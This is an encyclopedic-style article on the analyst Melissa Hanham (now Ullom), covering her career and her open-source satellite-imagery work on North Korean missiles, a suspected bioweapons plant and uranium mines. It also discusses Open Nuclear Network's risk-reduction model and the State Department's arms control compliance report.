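# Melissa Hanham: career and work in open-source monitoring of nuclear weapons

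## Who is Melissa Hanham, and where has she worked?

Melissa Hanham, who now works under the name Melissa Ullom, is an American analyst who uses satellite images, state media photographs and other public data to study nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, especially North Korea's. She is an affiliate of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Her CISAC biography, *Melissa Ullom*, credits her with nearly two decades of experience in government, universities and non-profit organisations, and describes her as a pioneer in using open-source intelligence to detect and monitor weapons of mass destruction. People usually supply such biographies themselves, so this one is more reliable about the posts she has held than in its praise of her work.

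Her published work is under the name Hanham. The Citadel's *OSINT Conference 2024 Guest Speakers*, a page from a military college in South Carolina, connects the two names. Many of the biographies under "Hanham" are out of date. For example, *Melissa Hanham* on 38 North, a website about North Korea, ends with a position she took up in 2011.

### Open-source intelligence and the satellites behind it

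Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is analysis based only on information that anyone may lawfully see or buy, such as satellite images, news photographs, trade records and social media. Much of this information is paperwork, and *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) also lists budget documents, data that states disclose under treaties, and freedom of information requests. Matt Korda works at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that publishes estimates of how many nuclear weapons each country has.

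Hanham spent most of her career at research centres and non-profit organisations, among analysts who practise open-source intelligence (OSINT) in public, before she took a government post. As Ashdown (2022) notes in *Public Open Source Analysis and Intelligence*, OSINT is an established discipline inside the American and British intelligence services, but people also apply the name to a very mixed group of public analysts. Ashdown argues that the activities sharing this label differ in ethically relevant ways.

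The terms "nonproliferation" and "verification" also recur in her job titles. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states or groups. An analyst in this field might investigate where a weapons programme buys its parts. The field also includes export controls, the rules on which sensitive goods a company may sell abroad, and Hanham has studied those as well as missiles. Verification means checking whether a state is keeping an arms control promise by comparing its actions with the text of the agreement. Her biographies show a shift from nonproliferation to verification. The 38 North page focuses on North Korea's procurement networks and Asian export controls, whereas the Carnegie Endowment's *Melissa Hanham*, which is undated but appears to be later, lists the monitoring and verification of arms control agreements first.

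Commercial satellites made much of this work possible for people outside government. According to Korda, the sharpest affordable images from most companies around 2010 had a resolution of close to one metre, meaning that each pixel covered a square of ground about a metre wide. An analyst could spot an aircraft on a runway at that resolution but could not tell its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better, which puts sixteen or more pixels where there used to be one. Others fly larger fleets with smaller sensors and can photograph the whole globe at 50 centimetres every day.

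The daily pictures matter as much as the sharp ones, because an analyst often wants to know what has changed since yesterday. In *Setting Your Moral Compass*, an August 2022 ethics workbook, Hanham describes two fictional students who check a few dozen North Korean sites this way and notice new dark objects on an airstrip. Their image has a resolution of 70 centimetres, so an error of one pixel at each end of an object makes its length uncertain by up to 1.4 metres. That is more than a tenth of the length of a city bus, which is about 12 metres long. Sharper images reduce this error but don't eliminate it.

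Synthetic aperture radar can image the ground through cloud and in darkness, when an ordinary camera can't. The satellite sends out radar pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes into one large image. If the satellite repeats its path, analysts can overlay images from different dates and calculate the difference. Korda describes a case in which an ordinary photograph showed only a road into a facility, while the radar comparison showed that something had disturbed the road's surface between the two dates. The method only detects the change, so an analyst has to work out whether construction, heavy vehicles or something else caused it.

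Korda gives two examples from the Federation of American Scientists to show how good such work can be without secret information. In 2010 his colleague Hans Kristensen and Robert S. Norris estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads. Just as they were about to publish, the Obama administration declassified the true number, which was 5,113. Kristensen also used a short Chinese state media video and satellite images to find a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres, where inflatable domes covered silos under construction. He did this by geolocation, which means working out where a picture was taken by matching what it shows to maps and satellite images. In 2021 other researchers, Korda among them, used similar domes to find three more fields within a month, with room for 320 new missile silos. Korda is describing his own team's successes, and a full account of the field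 would need its mistakes too. But outside sources confirmed the work in both cases, as the government released the warhead count and US Strategic Command quickly validated the silo finds.

Korda warns that satellite images can be prohibitively expensive for individual researchers, and that most experts outside government, himself included, had to teach themselves the tools. In a blog post on where to find satellite images, Hanham wrote that, working at a non-profit, she preferred the free ones. An analyst's employer therefore matters a good deal, since it may pay for the images and provide colleagues who can check the analyst's interpretation of them.

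### From Crisis Group to Monterey

Hanham has a bachelor's degree from Johns Hopkins University and a master's from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs. 38 North lists her subjects as international studies for the bachelor's and international security policy and East Asia for the master's, while her own 2022 biographical note lists international affairs for both. Neither biography gives the years of the degrees. She also has a Certificate of Nonproliferation from the Monterey Institute of International Studies in California, and she speaks English, Chinese and French.

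She then worked for the International Crisis Group, a non-governmental organisation that studies armed conflicts and proposes ways to prevent or end them. She worked in Beijing and Seoul, and CISAC credits her with opening the group's first office in Beijing. The biographies don't give her title or dates there, but they place the job before her move to Monterey.

Hanham joined the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), a research and training centre at what is now the Middlebury Institute, in 2011 as a Research Associate in its East Asia Nonproliferation Program. A conference biography from the Asan Institute, a policy institute in Seoul, gives the same year and title. Its wording is nearly identical to 38 North's biography, so the two probably come from one original and hardly count as separate confirmation.

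At CNS she studied North Korea's weapons programmes and the networks that supply them, and tried new ways of working with images, maps and three-dimensional models. She later became a Senior Research Associate, the title given in Wellesley College's undated biography, *Melissa Hanham*. That biography also links her to the institute's META Lab and to a course she taught there, "Geospatial Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis" (geospatial tools are software for data tied to a place on the earth's surface). An older biography on the arms control blog Arms Control Wonk, also titled *Melissa Hanham*, lists her course as "Open Source Analysis for Nonproliferation Studies" instead. It is unclear whether these were two courses or one that was renamed.

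Hanham wrote for the blog Arms Control Wonk while she was at CNS. Her author page there, *Melissa Hanham*, lists 18 posts between 2015 and 2017 and four podcast episodes. In her first post she said she worked for "Jeffrey", meaning Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist who had written for the blog since 2004. Several of her posts are lessons. One explains how to measure the height of a structure in Google Earth, another lists sources of satellite images, and a third is an exercise in working out where a photographer was standing. Her post "The F-Bomb" is about how easily a woman in the field comes to be seen as "the woman" rather than the expert.

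By 2018 she was also appearing regularly in the media. CNS's public list of its experts' media appearances has seven entries for her from 11 to 13 June 2018, around the time Donald Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. The outlets include the BBC World Service, MSNBC and Agence France-Presse.

Her last entry for the year is an interview of 23 October 2018 about an arms treaty with Russia, in which NPR (2018) introduced her as working at the Middlebury Institute. The list continues to 28 December but doesn't include her again. She may have left the institute late in the year, but an analyst can also go two months without being quoted in the news. She had a new employer by 9 March 2019, when Open Nuclear Network's *Satellite images reveal activity at North Korean rocket facility* (2019) described her as a North Korea expert with the One Earth Future Foundation. She therefore changed jobs sometime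 in the roughly four and a half months between the interview and that date.

### Vienna, Washington and Stanford

Hanham became Deputy Director of Open Nuclear Network (ONN), a new programme in Vienna created by One Earth Future, a private foundation in Colorado that funds work on preventing armed conflict. ONN set out to reduce the risk that a state uses nuclear weapons through error or misunderstanding. Hanham already had that title when she spoke on a panel in The Hague on 3 March 2020, according to ONN's *OEF Nuclear Programme Provides Perspective on Risk Reduction Methods* (2020). ONN officially launched on 10 March. Its launch announcement (Open Nuclear Network, 2020) named Laura Rockwood as Director. Rockwood is a lawyer who had spent 28 years at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

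Hanham also directed Datayo, the software platform the foundation used to gather open-source data for ONN's analysts. Open Nuclear Network's *Russia Says It Does Not Have to Share Data on Nuclear Blast*, an undated page that quotes her comments to ABC News, lists both of her titles. According to CISAC's biography, she also opened the Vienna office.

The date Hanham became deputy director is uncertain. The March 2019 page lists her at the foundation but gives no title at ONN, so she may have joined first and received the post later. The date she left is also uncertain. In her biographical note of August 2022, she placed both jobs in the past and called herself an independent expert on open-source intelligence. She had interviewed analysts for that workbook between 15 March and 9 April 2021, but she did not mention whether she was still at ONN then. She therefore left between March 2020 and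 August 2022, and neither she nor ONN gives a reason in these accounts. Fowler has since become Deputy Director, and ONN a programme of another organisation, PAX sapiens, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Marcy R. Fowler*.

According to the note of August 2022, Hanham was already an affiliate of CISAC and also sat on the board of trustees of the British American Security Information Council (BASIC) in London. EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *BASIC* describes the council as an independent, non-profit think tank concerned with nuclear risks and related threats to security. She knew it before then, since BASIC co-hosted the panel in The Hague. She no longer appears to be a trustee. Her name is on neither the official British register, Charity Commission's *Trustees BRITISH AMERICAN SECURITY INFORMATION COUNCIL*, whose latest appointments date from December 2024, nor the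 council's staff and board page, BASIC's *Our People*. The register shows only current trustees, so it gives no dates for her term.

By 2024 Hanham had moved into government. The Citadel lists her as Senior Advisor for Verification and Compliance at the US State Department, in the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. Her work there included the department's annual report to Congress on whether states keep their arms control commitments. If her August 2022 description of herself as independent was up to date, she started sometime between then and the 2024 conference.

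CISAC's biography describes her post at the department in the past tense, so she has left, but CISAC gives no date or reason. The biography also uses a different name for her bureau, "Arms Control and Nonproliferation". She may have stayed while the department reorganised the bureau, or the biography may use a newer name for the office she had left, so the name can't be used to date her departure.

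The record of her Stanford affiliation has a similar gap. Hanham was an affiliate in 2022 and is one now, as Ullom, with the State Department post in between. She may have kept the affiliation throughout, or given it up when she entered government and resumed it afterwards. CISAC's page gives no start date, and it lists no talks or publications from 2025 or 2026 that would show what she has worked on since. Jeffrey Lewis, for whom she worked in Monterey, is now also at CISAC, as a Senior Research Scholar, according to the author note that accompanies Lewis (2021) on Arms Control Wonk.

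## What did she learn about weapons programmes from public images?

At CNS, Hanham and her colleagues worked out where North Korea probably turned Chinese trucks into missile launchers, and estimated the size of a new submarine missile. She argued that a pesticide plant in Pyongyang could make biological weapons, and she led studies that used satellites to find and measure uranium mines. Her evidence was strongest on where a building stood or how large an object was, and much weaker on what a government meant to do with a building.

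### Measuring objects in photographs

Most of this work followed the same steps. The analyst collects a photograph or video still, often from state media, and works out where it was taken. She then finds something in the picture whose real size she can learn, uses it for scale, and builds a 3D model from her measurements. She compares the model with satellite images, and may search trade records and company announcements for the equipment she has seen. Finally, she states how far off the result could be.

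In May 2015 North Korea released pictures of a new missile rising from the sea. The missile's size was hard to judge with only sky and water around it, but Dave Schmerler, a research assistant at CNS, spotted a ship in one of the images and located it at Sinpo, on North Korea's east coast. In Arms Control Wonk's *Back of the Envelope on the DPRK’s New SLBM* (2015), Hanham used Google Earth to measure the ship at about 10.03 metres from stern to cabin. She loaded a video still showing both ship and missile into a free measuring program, set the scale using that length, and measured the missile several times. Her results of around 9 metres long and 1.5 metres in diameter suggested to her that the North Koreans were working from the R-27, a Soviet submarine missile.

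Hanham measured the missile's proportions in a sharper picture that didn't show the ship. It was 90.64 pixels long and 14.95 wide, a ratio of just over six to one, which was in line with her estimate. But an error in the scale would not change this ratio, and the scale was the main weakness. The method works only if the ship and missile are about equally far from the camera, and Hanham knew neither distance. If the missile was a tenth farther away than the ship, its true length would be 9.9 metres. She warned readers about this and about the poor quality of the still, and jokingly asked them not to set their missile defences by her figures. The ship was also a clue to how the missile was launched. State media had presented a launch from a submarine, but Hanham concluded that the missile had come from an underwater platform.

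Hanham used shadows to estimate the height of tall structures. On level ground, a tower's height is the length of its shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon. *How Tall Is That Gantry?*, her 2015 guide for Arms Control Wonk, shows how to estimate height without the arithmetic, with a launch tower in Iran as the example. She imported a satellite image into SketchUp, a free 3D modelling program, drew the base of the tower and pulled it upwards into a block. Google Earth gave the date of the image but not the hour, so she adjusted the time of day until the block's shadow lined up with the real one. Then she changed the block's height until the shadows were the same length, which gave a height of about 45 metres. Her model left out the raised pad under the tower, and she advised readers to add it for a better result. Uneven ground, crowded buildings and blurred images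 all increase the error. She credited the technique to the imagery analyst Frank Pabian.

### Where North Korea converted Chinese trucks

*That Ain't My Truck* (Lewis, Hanham and Lee, February 2014) used many more kinds of evidence to try to find out, for a question about sanctions, whether North Korea had itself turned imported Chinese trucks into missile launchers. On 15 April 2012 North Korea had paraded six apparent intercontinental missiles, known abroad as KN-08s, on Chinese-made vehicles. Each vehicle was a transporter-erector-launcher, a truck that carries a missile, raises it upright and fires it. Chinese officials told a UN panel that a company called Wanshan had exported six truck chassis in 2011, that North Korea had claimed to want them for logging, and that North Korea had added the launching equipment itself.

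Hanham had already written about the purchase in July 2012. In *North Korea’s Procurement Network Strikes Again*, she noted that the missiles in the parade might be fakes and focused on the vehicles carrying them. Wanshan and a Chinese state agency had both publicly announced the sale at the time, reporting that a foreign customer had paid 12 million yuan in advance on an order of 30 million. Neither named the customer or gave the number of vehicles.

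Jeffrey Lewis began the search for the workshop. According to Wyoming Public Media's *How Most Anyone Can Find Photos Of Secret Government Sites* (2014), he saw a North Korean propaganda film in August 2013 that showed launchers in an oddly shaped building. The few seconds of useful footage showed a KN-08 launcher in one hall and launchers for the Nodong, a shorter missile, in what looked like another.

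The team rebuilt the interior in SketchUp. One long wall had a row of high windows in an unusual pattern. The opposite wall had none, which suggested that it stood against another structure or was partly buried in earth. The windows on a short wall were irregularly spaced, and part of the roof rose into a cupola. From these features the team worked out the building's approximate dimensions and how it should look from outside. The cupola differed between clips, so they made two versions of the model.

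David Albright, who ran another group that analysed satellite images, told Wyoming Public Media that secret nuclear sites are hard to find because analysts don't know where to start. The team used published accounts from North Korean defectors to decide where to look. The accounts disagreed on details, but several placed launcher factories along about 10 kilometres of river valley in Chagang Province. The team then consulted maps made by volunteers, which marked anti-aircraft missile sites, and began searching in a part of the valley that North Korea seemed to be defending heavily.

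They found a building that matched a model, less than a kilometre from one of those missile sites. Lewis and colleagues called the building Site A. Older satellite images showed that North Korea had rebuilt the roof sometime between 2004 and 2011, which explained the two cupolas. Frank Pabian and Tamara Patton had made a model of the KN-08 and its truck from parade photographs, scaled to the dimensions in Wanshan's marketing material. The model missile could stand upright under the new roof, whereas the old roof had left room only for a Nodong. The team also bought new satellite images, including one from a low angle that showed windows on the south side with the same uneven spacing as in the video.

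One clip showed a Nodong launcher in front of a continuous row of windows that Site A did not have. Lewis and colleagues left open whether builders had altered the windows when they changed the roof or the clip came from Site B, a nearly identical building a few kilometres away.

The evidence for the location is good because the window pattern is distinctive and the team checked it in an image they had not used to build the model. The evidence that North Korea fitted the launching equipment there is less direct. A hall tall enough for an upright missile would suit that job, but it would also suit testing or repairing launchers that had arrived complete. The team first wrote that China "probably" exported only the chassis, but gave a plain "yes" in the study's conclusion. According to The Japan Times (2017), the UN panel also judged that the launcher was "most likely" a converted timber truck,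 although the panel had heard about the sale from Chinese officials. On 4 July 2017 a truck of the same type carried the missile in North Korea's first claimed intercontinental test.

Hanham worked on the study with others, including Amber Lee, a graduate research assistant at CNS. Hanham's name is on the images of the building models. The participants worked from Monterey, Washington and Vienna and shared files online. They bought satellite photographs for several hundred dollars. The radio report credits Lewis and "a team of students" and does not name Hanham, who was on the centre's staff.

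### The pesticide plant

Hanham published her most disputed finding on 9 July 2015, a month after state media showed Kim Jong Un touring the Pyongyang Bio-technical Institute. North Korea said the plant made pesticide. In *Kim Jong Un Tours Pesticide Facility Capable of Producing Biological Weapons* (38 North, 2015), she argued that it could also produce anthrax in military quantities.

She located the plant from photographs of its exterior. A transmission tower reflected in the windows also appeared in satellite images, which confirmed the location. Google Earth's older images showed that a large building project had begun there in the winter of 2010–11. The indoor photographs showed dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. Some of it was on the control lists of the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export rules to keep such goods out of chemical and biological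 weapons programmes. This suggested that North Korea had got around export controls.

Hanham inferred the equipment's purpose from history and cost. Iraq had made both pesticide and anthrax at one plant, and the Soviet Union had built a plant to make agricultural products in peacetime and weapons in war. North Korea had a known interest in biological weapons, and it could have bought the pesticide legally for much less than the equipment cost. She found it "hard to avoid the conclusion" that the institute was intended for anthrax production, but wrote that the images alone could not show that North Korea had broken the treaty banning biological weapons. She noticed surprisingly little security at the site, and thought one laboratory scene was probably staged, because a piece of safety equipment was not properly connected.

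North Korea denied the charge within days. AFP's *N Korea invites entire US Congress to visit alleged anthrax plant* (2015) reported that a spokesman for the country's National Defence Commission had challenged all 535 members of the US Congress to come and see the plant. Hanham told VICE News that this was more a flourish than a serious invitation. She said that if North Korea wanted to open the plant, it should invite qualified international inspectors and share the documents on how it had bought the equipment. Those documents would be relevant to whether the purchases broke sanctions, even if inspectors saw only pesticide.

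Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biological weapons specialist at George Mason University, made the main objection in "Potemkin or real?", published by the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 18 July 2017. Business Insider's *Everything we know about North Korea's bioweapons program* (2017) quotes her warning that judging a country only by its equipment can produce "grossly exaggerated evaluations of capabilities", as it had with Libya and Iraq. A working weapon also requires experienced scientists who can question their superiors, stable funding and reliable power. She thought North Korea might well have done exploratory research but was unlikely to have met those conditions. She thought Kim's visit was probably a message to the United States. Hanham had also suggested that it might be a veiled threat, so the two partly agreed.

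John Parachini disputed the inference on different grounds in 38 North's *Why We Should be Skeptical About Recent Reports* (2019). He pointed out that the pictures showed none of the guards or protective measures that a weapons plant would need. He added that no country which had revealed and dismantled a biological weapons programme had housed it in a dual-use facility. That contradicts Hanham's Iraqi and Soviet examples. Her position on this point is better supported, because she cites UN inspectors' findings for Iraq and a university study for the Soviet plant, while Parachini gives no source for his claim. His observation about security is harder to answer, particularly as she had made a similar one herself. Parachini did accept that the images revealed sanctions evasion.

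Hanham's argument about price is her best answer to the claim that she relied on equipment alone, but a government under sanctions may pay extra to make its own farm supplies. In *North Korea and Biological Weapons* (2020), Elisa Harris, who had worked on nonproliferation at the White House, reviewed two decades of American and South Korean government statements and found nothing in the official public record to show an advanced programme. She did not rule out a smaller effort, and she noted that in 2019 and 2020 the State Department had again accused North Korea of producing biological agents. The department made the accusations in its annual compliance report, on which Hanham later worked, and acknowledged in the same reports that the US government had only fragmented insight into the programme. The photographs are therefore good evidence that North Korea had obtained dual-use equipment,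 but they do little to show that it was making weapons.

### Uranium mines from above

Every nuclear weapons programme needs uranium, and the amount a country mines gives some idea of how much bomb material it could make. CNS published a series of studies on whether satellites could monitor this first stage. Lewis, Hanham, Joshua Pollack, Catherine Dill and Raymond Wang wrote one in December 2017. In *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in China and North Korea* (2018), Hanham, Liu and colleagues used China as a test case. China reports its uranium production, but most of what is known about North Korea's mines comes from a declaration it made in 1992.

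Open pits are the easiest mines to see. Underground mines have small entrances, but a large conveyor belt bringing rock to the surface can reveal one. Mines that dissolve the uranium underground and pump it up are the hardest to detect because they barely disturb the surface. Mills, which extract the uranium from the ore, leave piles and ponds of waste nearby, and thermal images can show whether that waste is fresh. A more serious problem is that uranium mines look much like copper mines. Hyperspectral sensors, which record light in many narrow bands, might tell the ores apart, but the only such satellite with public data had no images of the Chinese sites.

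To estimate a mill's output, the team used an equation by Lalitha Sundaresan of the National Institute of Advanced Studies in India and her colleagues. Its inputs are the ore grade (the percentage of uranium in the rock), the number of large settling tanks at the mill, and the area of each tank. For China's two largest mills, it gave 239 and 249 tonnes of uranium a year, against declared figures of 380 and 350. Hanham and colleagues called the declared and estimated production reasonably similar, although the estimates were about a third lower. No settling tanks were visible, so the estimates depended on the team's assumption that there were four of average size.

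North Korea had declared two sites, at Pakchon and Pyongsan. Pakchon appeared to have been idle for decades, but at Pyongsan the waste piles were growing and thermal images showed heat. The buildings there looked large enough for two to four tanks. The team had two sources for the ore grade. One defector gave a figure of 0.8 per cent, and a 1979 Hungarian diplomatic memo gave 0.26 per cent for one of two unnamed mines. They assigned the 0.26 per cent to Pyongsan, reasoning that North Korea would have put its larger mill where the ore was richer.

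| Assumed ore grade | Two tanks (tonnes of uranium a year) | Four tanks (tonnes of uranium a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 per cent | 273 | 529 |
| 0.8 per cent | 456 | 886 |

The highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. Doubling the number of tanks nearly doubles the estimated output, while tripling the ore grade raises it by about two thirds. A clear view of the tanks would therefore narrow the range more than a better figure for the ore grade. The satellite images gave good evidence that Pyongsan was active but only a rough estimate of its output. The team also identified three possible mines or mills that earlier researchers had missed.

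Hanham, Grace Liu and colleagues then moved the project to South Asia in *Monitoring Uranium Mining and Milling in India and Pakistan* (2018). A final paper, *Eyes on U* (2019), covered the limits of the methods. Liu was its lead author and Hanham the last of its eight authors. Joseph Rodgers, Mackenzie Best, Scott Milne and Octave Lepinard worked on all three of these later papers.

### Teaching and views on policy

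Hanham's teaching and research overlapped. She and Lewis taught a workshop on open-source analysis for the University of California, Berkeley, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Melissa Hanham Articles*. On Arms Control Wonk, she regretted that imagery analysis had no textbook and shared an unclassified American student handbook from 1996 instead. She also posted her students' work there, including 3D models of Iranian centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and credited Bo Kim, who had just finished her first year. With Lewis and Catherine Dill, she built Geo4Nonpro, a website where volunteers could help examine satellite images.

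Her writing on what governments should do about North Korea was a smaller part of her work. In "WTF: A Few Morning Thoughts on US-North Korea Relations", an article for Defense One, she argued that Kim did not need to "dance with Trump" because he had nuclear weapons of his own. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies summarises another of her articles as warning that both diplomacy and war would become more difficult and dangerous as North Korea's technology improved. That reasoning favours early action, but not necessarily talks over force. She also appeared by video before a Canadian parliamentary committee, alongside James Walsh of MIT, according to openparliament.ca.

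## What did she do at Open Nuclear Network and the State Department?

Hanham was second in command at Open Nuclear Network (ONN) and directed its software. ONN wanted every side in a nuclear crisis to have the same reliable information, and it worked only from public evidence. At the State Department, she led the production of a yearly US government report on whether countries are keeping their arms control promises, which rests partly on secret evidence.

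### How a nuclear war could start by mistake

ONN was most concerned that error, uncertainty or misdirection could lead to nuclear use as a conflict escalated. It began with the Korean Peninsula, and its analysts described how this could happen there in *ONN's Nuclear Risk Reduction Approach for the Korean Peninsula* (2020).

In one of ONN's examples, a nervous North Korean air defence crew fires without orders and brings down an American reconnaissance plane. North Korean fighters shot down such a plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, and the United States did not retaliate. ONN thought the American response could be "swift and devastating" if it happened again. North Korea has fewer means of striking back after an attack than the older nuclear powers, so it might be under pressure to use its nuclear weapons early.

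The analysts also worried about "redlines", the limits that a country warns its enemies not to cross. Leaders often keep these vague to leave themselves a choice, so an enemy can cross one without realising it. Military exercises are also easy to misread. In April 2013 North Korea reportedly moved one or two medium-range missiles to its east coast, kept them ready to launch for about a month and then removed them. Outsiders had to guess whether this was a show of force or the start of an attack.

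### Public data and trusted messengers

ONN's analysts gathered and interpreted public data, and a group of well-connected outsiders was supposed to take the results to governments. The analysts used Datayo to put different kinds of data in one workspace and discuss what they saw in real time.

To watch for a threat against American forces, for example, they planned to search North Korean state media in Korean and English for phrases such as "sea of fire". They could automatically transcribe state television and set alerts for the same phrases. They would also follow American presidential statements and military social media accounts, which might reveal that troops' families were leaving the region. Flight and ship trackers would show some military movements, and satellites would photograph known launch sites more often than usual.

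Open Nuclear Network acknowledged that this would miss some activity. North Korea's missile crews know when satellites pass overhead, and they often move at night. Radar images would help, but they are expensive and can be infrequent. Troop movements are also hard to follow with commercial satellites. After North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in 2010, analysts found images from before the attack that showed its artillery units digging positions. Such signs are much easier to recognise after an attack.

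Even a perfect picture of the missiles on the coast in 2013 would not have shown what North Korea meant to do with them. Hanham had run into the same limit in her earlier work. ONN's Engagement Network could have helped most with this problem. It was a group of outsiders made up of former officials, military officers, diplomats and other experts who could reach decision makers or the people around them. According to ONN, they would receive regular briefings, look for openings when the risk of conflict rose, and arrange meetings where they could present neutral information.

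Public data suited this plan because anyone could share it. A government may be unwilling to show its own satellite images to a rival, since they reveal what its satellites can do. But a retired general can hand over a brief based on commercial images and news reports, and the recipients can check the sources themselves.

Open Nuclear Network (ONN) named nine members of its engagement network in *ONN Announces Engagement Network Members*, including the Russian general Evgeny Buzhinskiy and the American arms control expert Robert Einhorn. They came from China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, five of the six countries that ONN considered central to the conflict. The sixth was North Korea, and ONN's director, Laura Rockwood, said that finding a North Korean member might be "a bit more challenging". This was a serious gap because the network had no member inside the government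 whose intentions were hardest to read.

### Vienna and neutrality

Open Nuclear Network (ONN) introduced Vienna as the home of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the organisation preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty, a UN disarmament office and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, though it did not say outright why it chose the city. Countries already send diplomats there to deal with these bodies, so ONN could meet people from rival governments without asking them to travel. Rockwood also knew the city well, having run a disarmament research centre there from 2015 to 2019, according to ONN's *Laura Rockwood*.

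ONN described itself as non-aligned, meaning that it took no country's side, and as "non-advocacy", according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Open Nuclear Network (ONN)*. Campaigning for sanctions or disarmament would have made it harder for ONN to persuade all six governments that its briefs were neutral. Its money came from an American foundation, which might have led officials in Beijing or Moscow to suspect an American bias.

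The 2020 paper is some evidence that ONN took neutrality seriously. ONN's analysts treated American strikes, joint exercises with South Korea and plans to kill the North Korean leadership as possible causes of war, alongside North Korea's missile tests. They also noted that South Korea had more and better short-range ballistic missiles than the North.

### What Hanham did there, and what came of it

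Besides opening the Vienna office, Hanham was "instrumental" in developing the Datayo platform, according to Open Nuclear Network (ONN). She wanted people outside ONN to use it too. When she discussed Datayo on the Arms Control Wonk podcast, ONN's *Melissa Hanham Interviewed by Arms Control Wonk* promoted it as a way for "regular folks" to try open-source analysis. She had tried something similar in Monterey with the volunteer website Geo4Nonpro.

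As deputy director, she also criticized Russia for saying it did not have to share data about an accidental nuclear blast. She told ABC News that Russia was "setting a terrible precedent" and that the information mattered for the safety of the world.

The Korean Peninsula paper was ONN's first report to the Engagement Network, whose members discussed it at their first meeting in September 2020. ONN presented it as the work of its whole analytical team, so it can't be taken as a statement of Hanham's personal views. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium lists two narrower studies from 2021, one by Xu Tianran in April on North Korea's missile submarines and one by Matthew Frank in July on construction at the Yusang-ni missile base. Hanham may have left ONN before one or both appeared.

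ONN's own accounts contain no evidence that a government used its briefs. Its announcement of the network's members describes the September meeting and a two-day online retreat in January 2021, but no meeting with a serving leader and no decision that a brief influenced. The briefs may still have had an effect, since private advice often leaves no public trace, but ONN's central idea, that shared facts would calm a crisis, has not been publicly tested.

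ONN had said it would expand to other conflicts if it could show a positive effect in Korea. A newer profile from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium shows that ONN later hired staff who work on Russia and Ukraine, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 would have been reason enough to hire them, whether or not its work in Korea had a positive effect.

Rockwood retired in 2022. Her successor, Andreas Persbo, had previously held leading posts at two European nuclear policy organisations, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Andreas Persbo Takes Office as ONN Director*. The consortium's earlier profile lists him as director with a One Earth Future email address, so ONN moved from One Earth Future to PAX sapiens sometime after he arrived.

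ONN still studies nuclear risk but has added other methods. It works with professional forecasters to estimate how likely nuclear dangers are, according to ONN's *Karim Kamel*. It also manages a coalition of non-governmental groups, according to ONN's *Olamide Samuel*. In April 2025 it held a workshop on false information about nuclear and radiological threats, according to ONN's *News and Events*.

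### The Compliance Report

At the State Department, Hanham worked on the annual report on arms control, nonproliferation and disarmament that Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the President to send Congress by 15 April. The Secretary of State prepares it and must consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the country's most senior military officer. The Director of National Intelligence must agree to it. If the President misses the deadline, the Director must send Congress a separate assessment of other countries by 15 June.

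The U.S. State Department's Compliance Report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2024), assessed the United States first and then other countries, with separate parts on nuclear, missile, chemical, biological and conventional weapons. It found the United States in compliance with all its obligations in 2023, and the next year's report reached the same conclusion about 2024. Because the U.S. government was assessing itself, there is likely to be some scepticism abroad about these findings.

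The department uses "violation" when the United States has decided that a country broke a legally binding agreement. It uses "compliance concern" when the United States has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. For political promises without legal force, it uses "adherence" instead of "compliance."

In April 2024, the U.S. State Department wrote that Iran's failure to cooperate fully with IAEA investigations raised concerns about whether it was meeting its duty to accept inspections. In the 2025 edition, the department called the same failure a violation, together with Iran's refusal to provide early design information about new nuclear facilities.

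The department also changed its wording on weapons. In 2024 it said that Iran was not carrying out the key development work needed for a testable nuclear device. A year later it said only that Iran had not manufactured a nuclear weapon. The second statement rules out less, because a country can do a good deal of design work before it manufactures anything. The department did not explain the change.

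A suspicion can stay in the report for many years because the law requires the government to keep discussing a significant issue until it has resolved the issue and told Congress how. In 2025 the department raised no new concerns about Burma, but it still listed the country and referred readers to its concerns from 2011 and 2012.

The April 2024 and April 2025 editions are the most likely to have come out during Hanham's time at the bureau. The Citadel listed the report among her duties in 2024, although she may have arrived after that year's edition was finished. Her Stanford biography gives the bureau a newer name than the 2025 edition does. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary responsible for arms control, told the Senate in March 2026 that a merger had created the new bureau. If the biography uses the bureau's name from when she worked there, she stayed beyond April 2025. It is unclear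 whether she worked on the 2023 or 2026 editions.

CISAC says that she "led the production" of the report, but other agencies had to be consulted and the intelligence director had to agree, so the findings were not necessarily hers. Her other duties included finding technologies to verify present and future treaties and advising on "emerging technology" treaties and commitments, though CISAC does not name the emerging technologies. Neither biography records anything she has said about artificial intelligence, machine analysis of images or fabricated satellite images. The nearest link is Datayo, where users could label data for machine-learning tools that might help verify arms control agreements.

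### How much evidence the public gets to see

The main complaint about the report predates her time at the State Department. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, where Matt Korda works, criticised the 2020 edition for making serious accusations with little public evidence. The department wrote that Russia had carried out experiments that released nuclear energy, but admitted in the next sentence that it did not know how many "supercritical or self-sustaining" experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. It made a vaguer charge against China, saying that it could not rule out activity that broke China's promise not to test. In both cases it kept further details in a secret annex. The federation also thought the Trump administration was using the report to justify leaving treaties.

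The law allows much of this secrecy. The department must publicly identify every compliance question as far as practicable, but it may put the detailed intelligence in classified annexes.

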